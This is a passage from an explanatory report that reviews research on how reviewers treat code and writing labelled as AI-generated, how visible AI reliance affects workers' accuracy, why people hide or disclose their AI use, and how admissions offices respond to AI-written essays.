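A reviewer could rate code labelled as AI-generated as highly as any other code and still read it differently. The Microsoft experiment did not settle whether reviewers do this, but other researchers have recorded where programmers look, which bugs they fix and which changes they accept.

### Longer looks at labelled passages

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four Python files. The code came from versions of two popular open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all of it. The researchers planted faults in the files and labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool. Each participant saw labels in two of the four files. The researchers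 rotated the labels so that some participants read a passage with a label and others read the same passage without one.

An eye tracker records fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between those spots. Total fixation time measures how long someone looked at a passage. The researchers used saccade length to measure thoroughness, because people who read closely tend to make shorter jumps than people who skim.

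Participants spent longer looking at passages labelled as AI-generated. They spent about 15 seconds on one six-line passage without the label and about 5 seconds more with it, an increase of a third. On a more complex 25-line passage, they spent about 15 seconds more with the label, an increase of 60%. There was almost no difference for passages they could read quickly.

The jumps, however, stayed about the same length, with the average for most passages differing by two or three pixels out of roughly 100. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that these participants had only spent more time on it.

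Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who stops to work out what a line would do with an empty file might make the same eye movements as before, but pause longer. The researchers cite earlier work in which programmers who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs, so the extra time may have been useful. The experiment can't show whether it was, because the researchers did not count the faults participants found.

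Besides stating the code's origin, the label was highlighted on the screen and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as documentation. Participants may therefore have spent part of the extra time comparing the code with its stated purpose, which reviewers might also do with human-written code if it came with a similar note.

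Twelve participants changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. The other 20 reported using the same standards throughout. One engineer soon decided that "it's all code" and that it needed careful review anyway.

### Repairing code from an early Copilot

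An earlier laboratory study, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), did count bugs. Its 28 participants, mostly students, were given three small Java projects containing code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, and the projects contained 12 bugs in all. Half of the participants were told beforehand that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 never realised.

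The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group. They did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They reported more effort and spent 23% more time looking at the screen. They also searched the code for definitions and uses of variables more often (4.6 times per task compared with 2.8), although that difference was not significant at the 5% level.

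Knowing the source could have helped because Copilot made some mistakes that people rarely make. In one task, it wrote the answers to the sample problem directly into a path-finding program. The fixed numbers confused one participant, who at first thought they must have some special meaning. A reader who knows that a machine wrote the code may stop looking sooner for a sensible human reason for it.

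Participants also thought that Copilot handled syntax better than logic, and some said they would check the logic more closely in AI-written code. Knowing a tool's weaknesses can raise a reviewer's sensitivity by directing the search for errors, but this knowledge goes out of date. In one error, Copilot gave a lion feathers, and a reviewer who expects similar mistakes from today's tools may look in the wrong places.

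The informed group's advantage may have come from using Copilot more rather than from reading the code better. Participants could use Copilot during the repairs, and the informed group used it nearly twice as often, though this difference also fell short of significance. The study also reveals little about false alarms, because every routine participants had to check contained at least one bug. A label that made people suspicious of all code might therefore have improved their repair rate too.

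### Accepting and rejecting revisions

The experiment described earlier from *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* included both correct and incorrect code. Complexity led people to accept more incorrect revisions, but the results did not show that the AI label affected their decisions or that it mattered more for complex code.

An experiment that splits 385 people into two equal groups, with each person making one decision, has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points in the acceptance rate when roughly half accept. The label could therefore have changed the acceptance rate by five or ten points without the researchers detecting it. An effect on incorrect revisions alone would be even harder to detect if only some participants saw one.

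In the eye-tracking study, Khojah's participants gave labelled code the most extra time when it was complex. Reviewers in the larger experiment also made more mistakes on complex code. If the extra time helped much, an AI label should have reduced those mistakes. But the two experiments used different tasks and labels, so this is weak evidence that the extra time did little to help.

Labels naming a machine as the author had modest effects before language models, too, as in Huang and colleagues' 2020 experiment with 37 students, described earlier. In Bertram and colleagues' 2020 experiment, automated repair tools had written all the code, but some of it was labelled as human-written. Reviewers who thought a change was automated looked less at the code and more at its tests.

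Reviewers' views of the code itself can matter a lot. In the security-patch experiment by Iannone and colleagues, participants rated each patch on five-point scales before they learned anything about its supposed source. Each extra point for preserving the program's existing behaviour multiplied the odds that they would choose that patch over the alternative by about 2.6, and each extra point for understanding how it fixed the flaw multiplied the odds by about 2.5.

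Later, when participants were told the patches' false origins, those who mentioned those origins in their explanations were more likely to switch patches. But the researchers had checked that both patches worked, so switching was not an error.

Other information, such as test results, may affect inspection as much as an AI label does. Participants knew that every patch had passed its tests. The 14 professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for the students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were secure because they had passed their tests. A reviewer who relies on a weak test in this way could miss a defect whether or not the code is labelled as AI-generated.

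### What reviewers say and what they do

Reviewers describe a stronger reaction to AI than the experiments have found. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners were more than twice as likely to say they would block a change over an unresolved doubt if AI had written it, a difference of 24 percentage points.

Respondents also said they would want different evidence for AI-written and human-written changes. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough to justify approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Unclear ownership was a reason for 29.3% to pause on AI-written changes, compared with 14.6% on human-written ones. Even if the code works today, a reviewer may reasonably worry that nobody will be able to explain it when it breaks.

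*Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that respondents were also cautious about routine work. For changes that only added tests, 81 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version without further explanation and 39 were more willing. This reluctance had no clear relationship with experience in code review, so it does not seem to be limited to beginners.

The experiment had 385 participants, so a 24-point difference in decisions would probably have been visible. One possible reason it found none is that participants could read the revision, whereas the survey asked about code the reviewer could not verify. Where code came from should matter less once someone has inspected it. But if that were the whole explanation, the label should have mattered more for complex code, which is harder to inspect. The experiment found no such pattern, although detecting one would take many more participants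 than detecting an overall effect.

People may also describe their own behaviour inaccurately. Many of Khojah's participants believed they had read labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed little sign of it. Survey respondents each answered questions about both human and AI code, which encourages them to contrast the two, and professionals might feel they should give the cautious answer.

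Records of real projects don't show consistent caution either. In the public GitHub projects analyzed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, reviewers merged changes written by AI agents several times faster than human-written changes and discussed them less, even per line. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen nearly to the level for human-written changes, about 14%. Developers may have become more careful, but the kinds of projects and tasks in the data could also have changed.

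Counting reviews doesn't show how independent they were. The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes, while 21.5% of human-written changes had no reviewer other than their author. Agent-written changes can appear to get more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the analysis counts that developer as a reviewer. Another study that the paper cites found that, over time, individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less, which would suggest they were becoming less cautious.

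### Whether AI-written code has more defects

Extra scrutiny makes more sense if AI-written code is more defective. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied 3.52 million code changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026, across all languages, and analysed C++ more closely. Google's tools recorded whether a person or an AI produced each piece of text as it entered the code, so the researchers did not have to guess its origin later.

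| Measure for C++ changes | AI-generated relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Review discussions that blocked submission | 1.92 times |
| Review comments | 1.39 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Correctness and safety warnings, adjusted for amount of code | 0.94 times |
| Changes later reverted | about 0.9 times |

At Google, AI-generated changes failed to build more often than human-written ones, but engineers were slightly less likely to revert them after submission. Automated checks found slightly fewer correctness and safety problems in AI code than in the same amount of human code. These checks covered the submitted versions, after review had already removed some problems. The lower revert rate is therefore a good sign for AI code that has passed Google's checks, but weaker evidence of the quality of what the AI first produced.

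The extra review work may be mostly due to the size of the changes. The median AI-generated change altered 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written changes, and the review comparisons don't adjust for this. A change 2.7 times as long would probably attract more comments whoever wrote it. Tran and colleagues also don't test whether knowing about the AI's role affected how much reviewers objected.

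Size alone can greatly raise the chance that a change contains at least one defect. Suppose each line is equally likely to be defective, whoever wrote it, and a 33-line change has a 10% chance of containing a defect. The chance for an 89-line change is then:

1 − 0.9^(89/33) = 25%

The calculation is too simple because it assumes that defects occur independently, but it shows why a reviewer should look at the size of a change before its label. A 20-line change written by AI may deserve less suspicion than a 200-line change written by a person.

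AI code at Google had particular weaknesses. Warnings about unnecessary copying and memory allocation were 39% more common than in human code, and AI code used about twice as many loops and fewer standard library functions. Over the year, compute use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by people, and memory use about 8% more. Inefficiencies like these would rarely lead anyone to revert a change, so a reviewer has to look for them deliberately.

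These weaknesses may not last. In a small test, the researchers asked a coding agent to rewrite 50 C++ functions, and warnings fell from 1.26 to 1.12 per function when they told it which inefficiencies to avoid. The main dataset also combines a year of different models, from simple autocomplete to agents, so its averages may not describe any current tool well.

For code that goes through checks like Google's, it is reasonable to assume at first that an AI-written change is about 30% more likely than a human-written one to fail early, and about as likely to cause serious trouble after it passes. Suppose 10% of human-written changes and 13% of AI-written ones are defective, and a test passes all the sound changes but only a tenth of the defective ones. The chance that a change is defective after passing is then about 1.1% if a human wrote it and 1.5% if AI did. That difference is too small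 to explain why survey respondents would block AI-written changes more than twice as often.

The respondents may face worse odds than reviewers at Google, however. An open-source maintainer who receives a large change from a stranger may have weak tests and no way of knowing whether anyone has read the code. Older evidence on security is also less favourable to AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with 47 people, in which those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The right prior depends on the tool and the checks the code has already passed, so Google's averages could be badly wrong elsewhere.

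### What happens to unlabelled code

A reviewer who has an hour for ten changes might read the ones labelled as AI-generated closely, hurry through the rest, and miss a defect in human-written code. Labels had a similar effect in the news-picture experiment described earlier, where labelling AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims shown with human-made ones.

None of the code experiments described here measured whether reviewers missed more defects in unlabelled code because other code was labelled. In Tang's study, all the code that participants had to check came from Copilot. Khojah and colleagues recorded how long people looked at the passages they had chosen to label, but did not report whether the rest of a labelled file got less attention. They also checked whether a label in one file affected how long people looked at those passages in later files, and found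 no clear effect. This is mildly reassuring, but participants had up to ten minutes for each file, so they did not have to take time from one to spend on another.

There is some evidence that developers shift their attention within a single task. In Tang and colleagues' study, the informed group spent less time than the other group reading the instructions (49 seconds versus 67) and more time on the code. They still fixed more bugs, perhaps because comments in the code repeated most of the instructions. Bertram's reviewers similarly shifted their attention from the code to its tests.

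The possible loss for unlabelled code depends heavily on how much code has a label. If total review time is fixed, *s* is the share of review time that labelled code would normally take, and reviewers spend a fraction *x* more time on it, then:

cut in time for unlabelled code = *x* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

AI's share of new code at Google rose from 29% to 69% during the study. If all of it had been labelled and reviewers had given it a third more time, as Khojah's participants did with the six-line passage, the time left for human-written code would have fallen by 14% at the start of the year and by nearly three-quarters at the end, assuming total review time stayed the same. Reviewers would probably have noticed long before then and stopped giving labelled code so much extra time, so the label would then have done little to direct their attention.

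Shifting some review time to labelled code can still be the right choice if that code has more defects. Suppose a reviewer has 20 minutes for two equally long files, one labelled and one not. In every ten minutes spent on a file, the reviewer finds half of its remaining defects. The unlabelled file has 10 defects, and the table shows how many the reviewer finds in total.

| Minutes on labelled and unlabelled file | Labelled file has 10 defects | Labelled file has 13 defects | Labelled file has 20 defects |
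|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| 12 and 8 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 15.6 |
| 15 and 5 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 15.9 |

If the labelled file has twice as many defects as the other, a reviewer with 20 minutes finds the most defects by spending 15 of them on it. If it has 30% more, the best split is about 12 minutes to 8, which finds barely more defects than an even split. Spending 15 minutes on the labelled file would then find fewer defects than ignoring the label.

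## Workers whose reliance on AI was visible to an evaluator

People who expect others to think less of them for using AI may rely on it less, even when it would improve their work. Almog tested this in July 2025 by hiring 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace, to sort blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. One freelancer later withdrew their data.

Each freelancer classified 50 images. For each image, they picked a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and none of them was that accurate alone.

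The job paid $10, and an HR specialist's scores would help decide who could come back for another session at $20. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for a random two-thirds of them, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another session of the same task with the AI's help.

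| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |

Workers whose switching was visible made about two fewer switches over the 50 images and got about 1.4 fewer images right. The share who beat the AI's 85% accuracy fell from 24.7% to 18.5%. The effect was similar for men and women, and for workers with more and less experience on the platform.

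### Why extra time did not compensate

Workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answer when their switching was visible, but the evidence for this is weak. Their first answers were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because looking longer at a blurred image reveals little. They spent no longer deciding whether to switch, though more thought at that stage might have helped them judge which answer was better.

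They could also have made up for switching less by choosing their switches better. In Almog's model, a worker has confidence *p* in her own answer, and the AI's answer is right with probability *κ*. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If she expects a penalty for switching, worth *λ* in accuracy, she switches only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*

Suppose *κ* is 85% and *λ* is 10 percentage points. She now keeps her own answer whenever she is at least 75% sure of it. In the model, each switch she gives up would have raised her chance of a right answer by at most 10 points.

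The real workers lost much more than that. Seeing the AI's recommendations raised their accuracy by 23.8 points when switching was hidden from the evaluator and by 20.3 points when it was visible. Visibility reduced switching by 4.3 points and accuracy by 3.5 points, so workers lost about 0.8 right answers for each switch they gave up. The average switch in the hidden group added about as many right answers, so workers were not giving up only the switches where the choice was close.

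Almog checked this by randomly undoing 14% of the switches in the hidden group's answers. The gain from AI fell to 20.4 points, almost exactly the visible group's result. The visible group's extra caution was therefore no better than ignoring some recommendations at random.

### What the workers feared

Half of the workers whose switching was visible also read that the specialist knew all the candidates had good records on the platform. This reassurance did not help, as they cut their switching by 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 points for those who did not read it. Workers often said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

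Almog tested what workers thought heavy AI use would signal by letting them choose one strength for the firm to mention in public feedback on their profile. Among workers whose feedback would not mention their reliance on AI, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 25.8% of those who expected it to show whether they had relied on AI more than average. Almog concludes that workers feared seeming unsure of themselves. The instructions warned the second group that heavy reliance might worry employers, which may have increased the concern, but did not say which strength to choose. Effort was still the most common choice in both groups.

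The workers' fears matched how they judged others. Almog had 93 of the returning workers score 20 profiles showing other workers' accuracy and reliance on AI. Each percentage point of accuracy added about one point to the score, and each percentage point of AI reliance subtracted 0.36. Adopting three recommendations therefore lowered the score by 1.08 points, slightly more than one wrong answer did. The evaluators had no financial reason to punish AI use, because their bonus depended on the next-session accuracy of a worker they had rated highly.

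Penalizing reliance may have been reasonable. A score on 50 images is partly luck, and of two people with the same final accuracy, the one who switched to the AI's answer less often probably got more right unaided, which could be a sign of skill. But workers would also have the AI's help in the next session, and someone who had ignored good recommendations might ignore them again.

### A weaker human check

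Whenever the AI disagreed with the freelancers, they had to accept or reject its answer, so they served as the human check on its output. Expecting a penalty for relying on the AI made them less willing to accept its answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An employer who tracks how often reviewers override an AI, hoping to catch people who approve everything, could cause the same problem. Reviewers would override the AI more often, and the employer might mistake that for better checking.

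Making reliance visible won't always reduce accuracy. These workers were already switching to the AI's recommendation too rarely; accepting every recommendation would have made them about 85% accurate. Reviewers who accept too many wrong suggestions, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment did, might benefit from some pressure to disagree, if they have enough skill to disagree in the right cases.

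### When hiding AI use pays

Almog's workers could not hide their switching, so their only way to look less reliant on AI was to use it less. In most jobs, people can also use AI and not mention it. A worker who cares only about the likely penalties should disclose when

disclosure penalty < chance of exposure × exposure penalty

The exposure penalty is what the worker loses if someone else reveals the AI use. Schilke and Reimann found that it is larger than the penalty for disclosing the use. Suppose the penalties are 10 for disclosure and 16 for exposure. The worker is then better off disclosing only if the chance of exposure is above 10/16, or 62.5%. The earlier condition for content creators has the same form, with penalties of 1 − *f* and 1 − *kf*.

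| | Disclosure penalty | Exposure penalty | Disclosure pays if exposure is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 16 | 62.5% |
| Colleagues tolerate disclosed use | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Employer also punishes hidden use | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| All AI use becomes more shameful | 14 | 20 | 70% |

In the last row, both penalties rise by the same amount, yet hiding becomes more attractive.

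Some evidence suggests the disclosure penalty can be reduced. In Atlassian's experiment with office workers, participants rated a colleague who used AI to support the team and client more favourably than one who used it to save time. For an important project, 51% would recommend the first colleague and 43% the second, though both did worse than a colleague who didn't mention AI. Among participants who said their workplace celebrated AI use, the tendency to see AI users as lazy almost disappeared. But Atlassian did not randomly assign participants to workplaces, so the culture may not be the cause.

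*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common practice among 41 freelancers interviewed was to disclose AI use only if the client asked. Most who kept quiet did so because they thought AI use was so common that mentioning it would be unnecessary or awkward, not because they feared the client's reaction. One compared disclosure to discussing with a boss which software to use for email.

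Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers thought clients could usually recognise AI-assisted work, so some took a client's silence as consent. Clients were much less confident that they could recognise it. In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would.

Bans on AI made this worse. Clients who banned it still expected freelancers who broke the ban to say so, but freelancers often saw a ban as a reason to keep quiet, since disclosure would only confirm misconduct. In the condition above, a ban raises the penalty for disclosing AI use towards the penalty for being exposed, so a freelancer is better off disclosing only if exposure is nearly certain.

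### How many workers hide it

Estimates of concealment vary widely, partly because surveys ask different questions. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It found that 57% of employees had used AI in ways that were not transparent. Melbourne Business School's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), describes these employees as hiding their AI use and presenting AI-generated work as their own. But the survey asked about the two separately, and the 57% includes people who had used AI in these ways only rarely.

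In the spring of 2026, nearly 80% of 1,006 American office workers surveyed by Atlassian said they were open about their AI use with managers and colleagues. Both figures could be right, because a person who is usually open may still have hidden AI use once. Norms may also have changed between the surveys, and the samples came from different countries and jobs.

In the Chicago Booth Review podcast episode *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the economist Alex Imas agrees that how people misreport their AI use depends on context. Students may under-report it out of shame, while employees may exaggerate it if their employer wants them to use AI.

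Records of what people did are more reliable than surveys, but they are rare. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) directly asked paid participants in online research whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said they had. They also ran a list experiment, which asks people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Adding a statement about AI use to some people's lists raised the average count by 0.14, which implies that 14% had used AI.

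In a separate group of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who shared their chat histories, 68% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the ones who shared their histories, at least 43% of all the surveyed workers (63% × 68%) would have used AI on a study, far more than either survey estimate.

Shame may explain only part of that gap, because the list method gave a low figure even though it lets people answer without admitting anything. People may also have forgotten the AI help, which appeared in only 1% of the 712,930 submissions from those who shared their histories, and 5% of those people made 64% of the assisted submissions.

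These workers also risked little if their AI use was discovered. Researchers paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They also paid for all 60 submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. With so little risk, even a small penalty for disclosing AI use would make staying silent the better choice.

Workers' use of AI may also depend on who will judge the work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write image captions, telling some that a graduate student would grade them and others that ChatGPT would. Those who expected ChatGPT to grade them were nearly twice as likely to use outside help, a difference of 9.7 percentage points. The researchers inferred this use mainly from pasted text. People may be more reluctant to use AI when a human will judge them, but the participants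 may also have thought ChatGPT would prefer text written with AI.

### Voluntary and mandatory disclosure

The simple condition assumes that people who don't disclose AI use are penalized only if someone exposes it. But if evaluators know that many people hide AI use, they may also mark down those who say nothing. *AI and the research assistant (2026)* includes this inference from silence in its model of voluntary disclosure in economics papers.

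In the earlier example, 50 of 100 workers used AI and 10 disclosed it, so 40 of the 90 silent workers were AI users. An evaluator who knew this might give each silent worker 44% of the disclosure penalty, or 4.4 points out of 10. Disclosure would then pay whenever the chance of exposure was above

(10 − 4.4) / (16 − 4.4) = 48%

If 40 of the 50 AI users disclosed, only 10 of the 60 silent workers would be AI users. The penalty for silence would fall to 1.7 points, and disclosure would be worthwhile only above 58%. As more people disclose, silence becomes weaker evidence of AI use, so the remaining users gain more by staying silent.

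Working in a team could make disclosing AI use less damaging to each author, because a statement that the team used AI doesn't reveal who used it. The model therefore predicts that papers disclosing AI use will have more authors on average, if all authors have similar preferences. But in the raw data, single-author papers disclosed AI use more often than papers with any larger number of authors. Something other than shared blame must also matter, such as disagreement among co-authors about whether to mention the AI use.

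An organisation can instead require disclosure and punish people it catches hiding AI use. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* models such a rule on a content platform. At moderate levels of AI quality, creators whose audiences most dislike AI make their work by hand, those with tolerant audiences disclose AI use, and those in between hide it. A heavier penalty leads some of those hiding AI use to disclose it, but it also leads some creators to stop using AI.

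In the model, mandatory disclosure always makes AI use more visible, but it also lowers creators' total earnings. The platform gains from requiring disclosure only when AI content is moderately valuable and saves a moderate amount of money. Once AI content is good enough, the platform earns most by not penalising undisclosed AI use. These conclusions depend on the platform's aim of profiting from viewers' attention. A hospital or software company that mainly wants to avoid defects might reasonably keep a penalty that a video platform would drop.

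Another assumption in the model is that creators wrongly flagged for using AI can clear their names without losing anything. Real detectors make mistakes, and a worker may struggle to prove she wrote something herself. A heavier exposure penalty would then also hurt honest people, who could not avoid it through disclosure because they have no AI use to disclose.

### What a reviewer loses when AI use is hidden

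A reviewer who doesn't know that AI helped produce a piece of work cannot check specifically for the mistakes the tool tends to make. Programmers in the experiment by Tang and colleagues fixed more bugs when they knew Copilot had written the code.

AI use can also make it harder to tell where the author was unsure. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, looking for ways AI use hides information that colleagues normally rely on, such as how much attention and effort someone gave a task. Of the cases where interviewees described AI covering up their uncertainty, 93% involved creating or allowing this, and under 2% involved resisting it. A hesitant sentence can show a reviewer which figure to check, but an AI tool may replace it with a confident sentence.

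Interviewees took more care to be able to explain and defend their work. They described protecting that ability, for example by checking citations, more often than letting themselves lose it. But a language model classified the interviews, and it agreed poorly with human coders on this category.

Hidden AI use can also make two checks look independent when they are not. Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss one error in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, one error in 25 gets past both. If both rely entirely on the same AI tool and it misses the same errors each time, one in five gets past both. A reviewer who knew the author had used the tool could check the work another way.

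To measure whether AI-assisted work has more defects, an organisation also needs to know which work was AI-assisted. If most users hide their use of AI, the records will mix their work with work done without it, and reviewers will have no reliable defect rate on which to base a discount.

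## Admissions essays written with AI

Universities ask for essays to learn about applicants, and reading a chatbot-written essay more closely won't tell them much about the person who submitted it. Reviewers can inspect code closely enough that its origin no longer matters, but they can't do this with admissions essays, which makes these essays the strongest case for judging work by its origin.

### Why writing was evidence about the writer

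Economists call this *costly signalling*, an idea Michael Spence set out in 1973. A signal is informative when it is easier for strong candidates to send than for weak ones. Suppose a tailored job application takes a skilled programmer two minutes and an unskilled one 20, because the unskilled programmer first has to work out what the job involves. If the better chance of getting the job is worth ten minutes of effort, only the skilled programmer will write one. An employer can then find skilled people by looking for tailored applications. Once a chatbot can write one for anybody in seconds, both programmers send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

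AI can make it easier for evaluators to tell experts from non-experts if it helps the experts more, according to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of entrepreneurs and job candidates. The study reports this pattern among people from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because imperfect English had been hiding their expertise. Overall, though, AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at distinguishing skilled candidates from less qualified ones, according to Columbia Business School.

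Application essays have never tested only the applicant. Education Week (2024) reported that nearly a quarter of the students admitted to Harvard's class of 2027 had paid a private admissions consultant, which colleges allow. A polished essay could therefore reflect a family's money as well as a student's ability.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence that reviewers learn less from writing when it takes little effort to produce comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online labour platform, from 2021 to mid-2024. They had a language model score a large share of the written proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each was tailored to the job. They measured effort as the time between a worker opening the job post and applying.

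Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting their bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to care about proposals, because workers who spent longer on one tended to tailor it more and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

By spring 2024, the value of a better proposal had fallen to about $15. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took less time tended to score higher. A proposal's score no longer predicted whether the worker would earn five stars. The time spent on the proposal still predicted this, but employers couldn't see how long it had taken.

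Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The real effect is probably smaller, because actual proposals remained somewhat useful to employers. The simulation also relies on the researchers' model to infer ability from workers' effort and prices.

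Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that on the same platform, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job post and the worker's chance of a callback fell by 51% after the AI tool became available. Access to the tool still raised callback rates, so workers had a reason to use it even though it made everyone's letters less informative.

### A master's programme that banned AI

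*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to a competitive public policy master's programme in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted only those it classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one such essay, including 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The detector flagged only about 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of the increase.

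Essays also got better. A language model scored them on seven qualities, from grammar to evidence of leadership, and the researchers weighted the scores to match the judgments of five admissions officers. Grammar, style and clarity improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants. The content improved less, and some of that improvement began before then.

### Estimating the admission penalty

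In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each flagged essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower probability of admission. But applicants who used AI also differed from other applicants in many ways, so Isley and colleagues used double machine learning. One model predicted how many flagged essays an applicant would submit, using about 400 facts such as grades, test scores, work history and the strength of recommendation letters. Another used the same facts to predict whether the applicant would be admitted. The researchers then checked whether applicants with more flagged essays than predicted were admitted less often than predicted.

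They did, by an estimated 1.5 percentage points per flagged essay (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 2.7). Applicants with at least one flagged essay had 2.32 on average, which implies an average drop of about 3.5 points for them. A different detector gave similar results.

Adjusting for essay quality as well raised the estimate to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the typical AI user. An increase would be expected if AI improved the essays and the improvement hid part of the penalty. But the larger figure is harder to interpret. If AI improves people's writing, an applicant with an AI-written essay is probably a weaker writer than one who wrote an equally good essay without AI, and officers may notice the difference elsewhere in the application.

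Adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics removed about four-fifths of the original gap. Unmeasured characteristics could explain some of the rest. For example, an applicant in a hurry might both use AI and write vaguely about why they want to join this programme, and a scoring rubric could miss the vagueness. Isley and colleagues had nearly everything the officers saw, which limits this problem, but they had to reduce each application to numbers. They also left out the 2025 decisions, because the programme had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their early results.

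### Whether officers can recognise AI writing

The office did not use AI detectors, so it could penalise only the AI use that its staff noticed. To test whether they could notice it, Isley and colleagues asked five officers to read up to 100 past essays, half of them AI-written, and rate each on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI".

The officers' AUC was 0.70, so they would rate a randomly chosen AI essay as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an experiment reported in *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, recruiters did no better than chance at telling which cover letters job-seekers had written with access to ChatGPT. Those job-seekers used an older model and may have written much of the text themselves.

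Of the essays that officers placed on the AI side of the scale, the detector classified 67.8% as AI-written, so about 32% of their suspicions were wrong. Of those they placed on the human side, 29.6% were AI-written. Since half of all the essays were AI-written, the share *s* that officers suspected must satisfy

0.678 × *s* + 0.296 × (1 − *s*) = 0.5

which gives *s* = 53%. It follows that officers suspected about 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones.

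An applicant who wrote an essay unaided therefore had about a one-in-three chance of being suspected. The 32% error rate depends on the even split the researchers chose. In a real pool with fewer AI essays, a larger share of the suspicions would fall on applicants who had followed the rules. The table applies the same two rates to 1,000 essays, using the detector's figures for each year.

| Share of essays mainly AI-written | AI essays suspected | Human essays suspected | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
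|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test) | 360 | 170 | 32% |
| 29.4% (2025) | 212 | 240 | 53% |
| 21.9% (2024) | 158 | 266 | 63% |
| 9.0% (2023) | 65 | 309 | 83% |

These figures are rough, partly because officers who are not looking for AI may suspect fewer essays. Some essays in the human column also contain AI text, because the detector's strict setting does not count mixed essays or less certain cases as AI. Counting them raises the 2025 share from 29.4% to 53.7%. It also lowers the share of wrong suspicions to about 29%, if officers notice partial AI use as easily as they notice an essay written mainly by AI.

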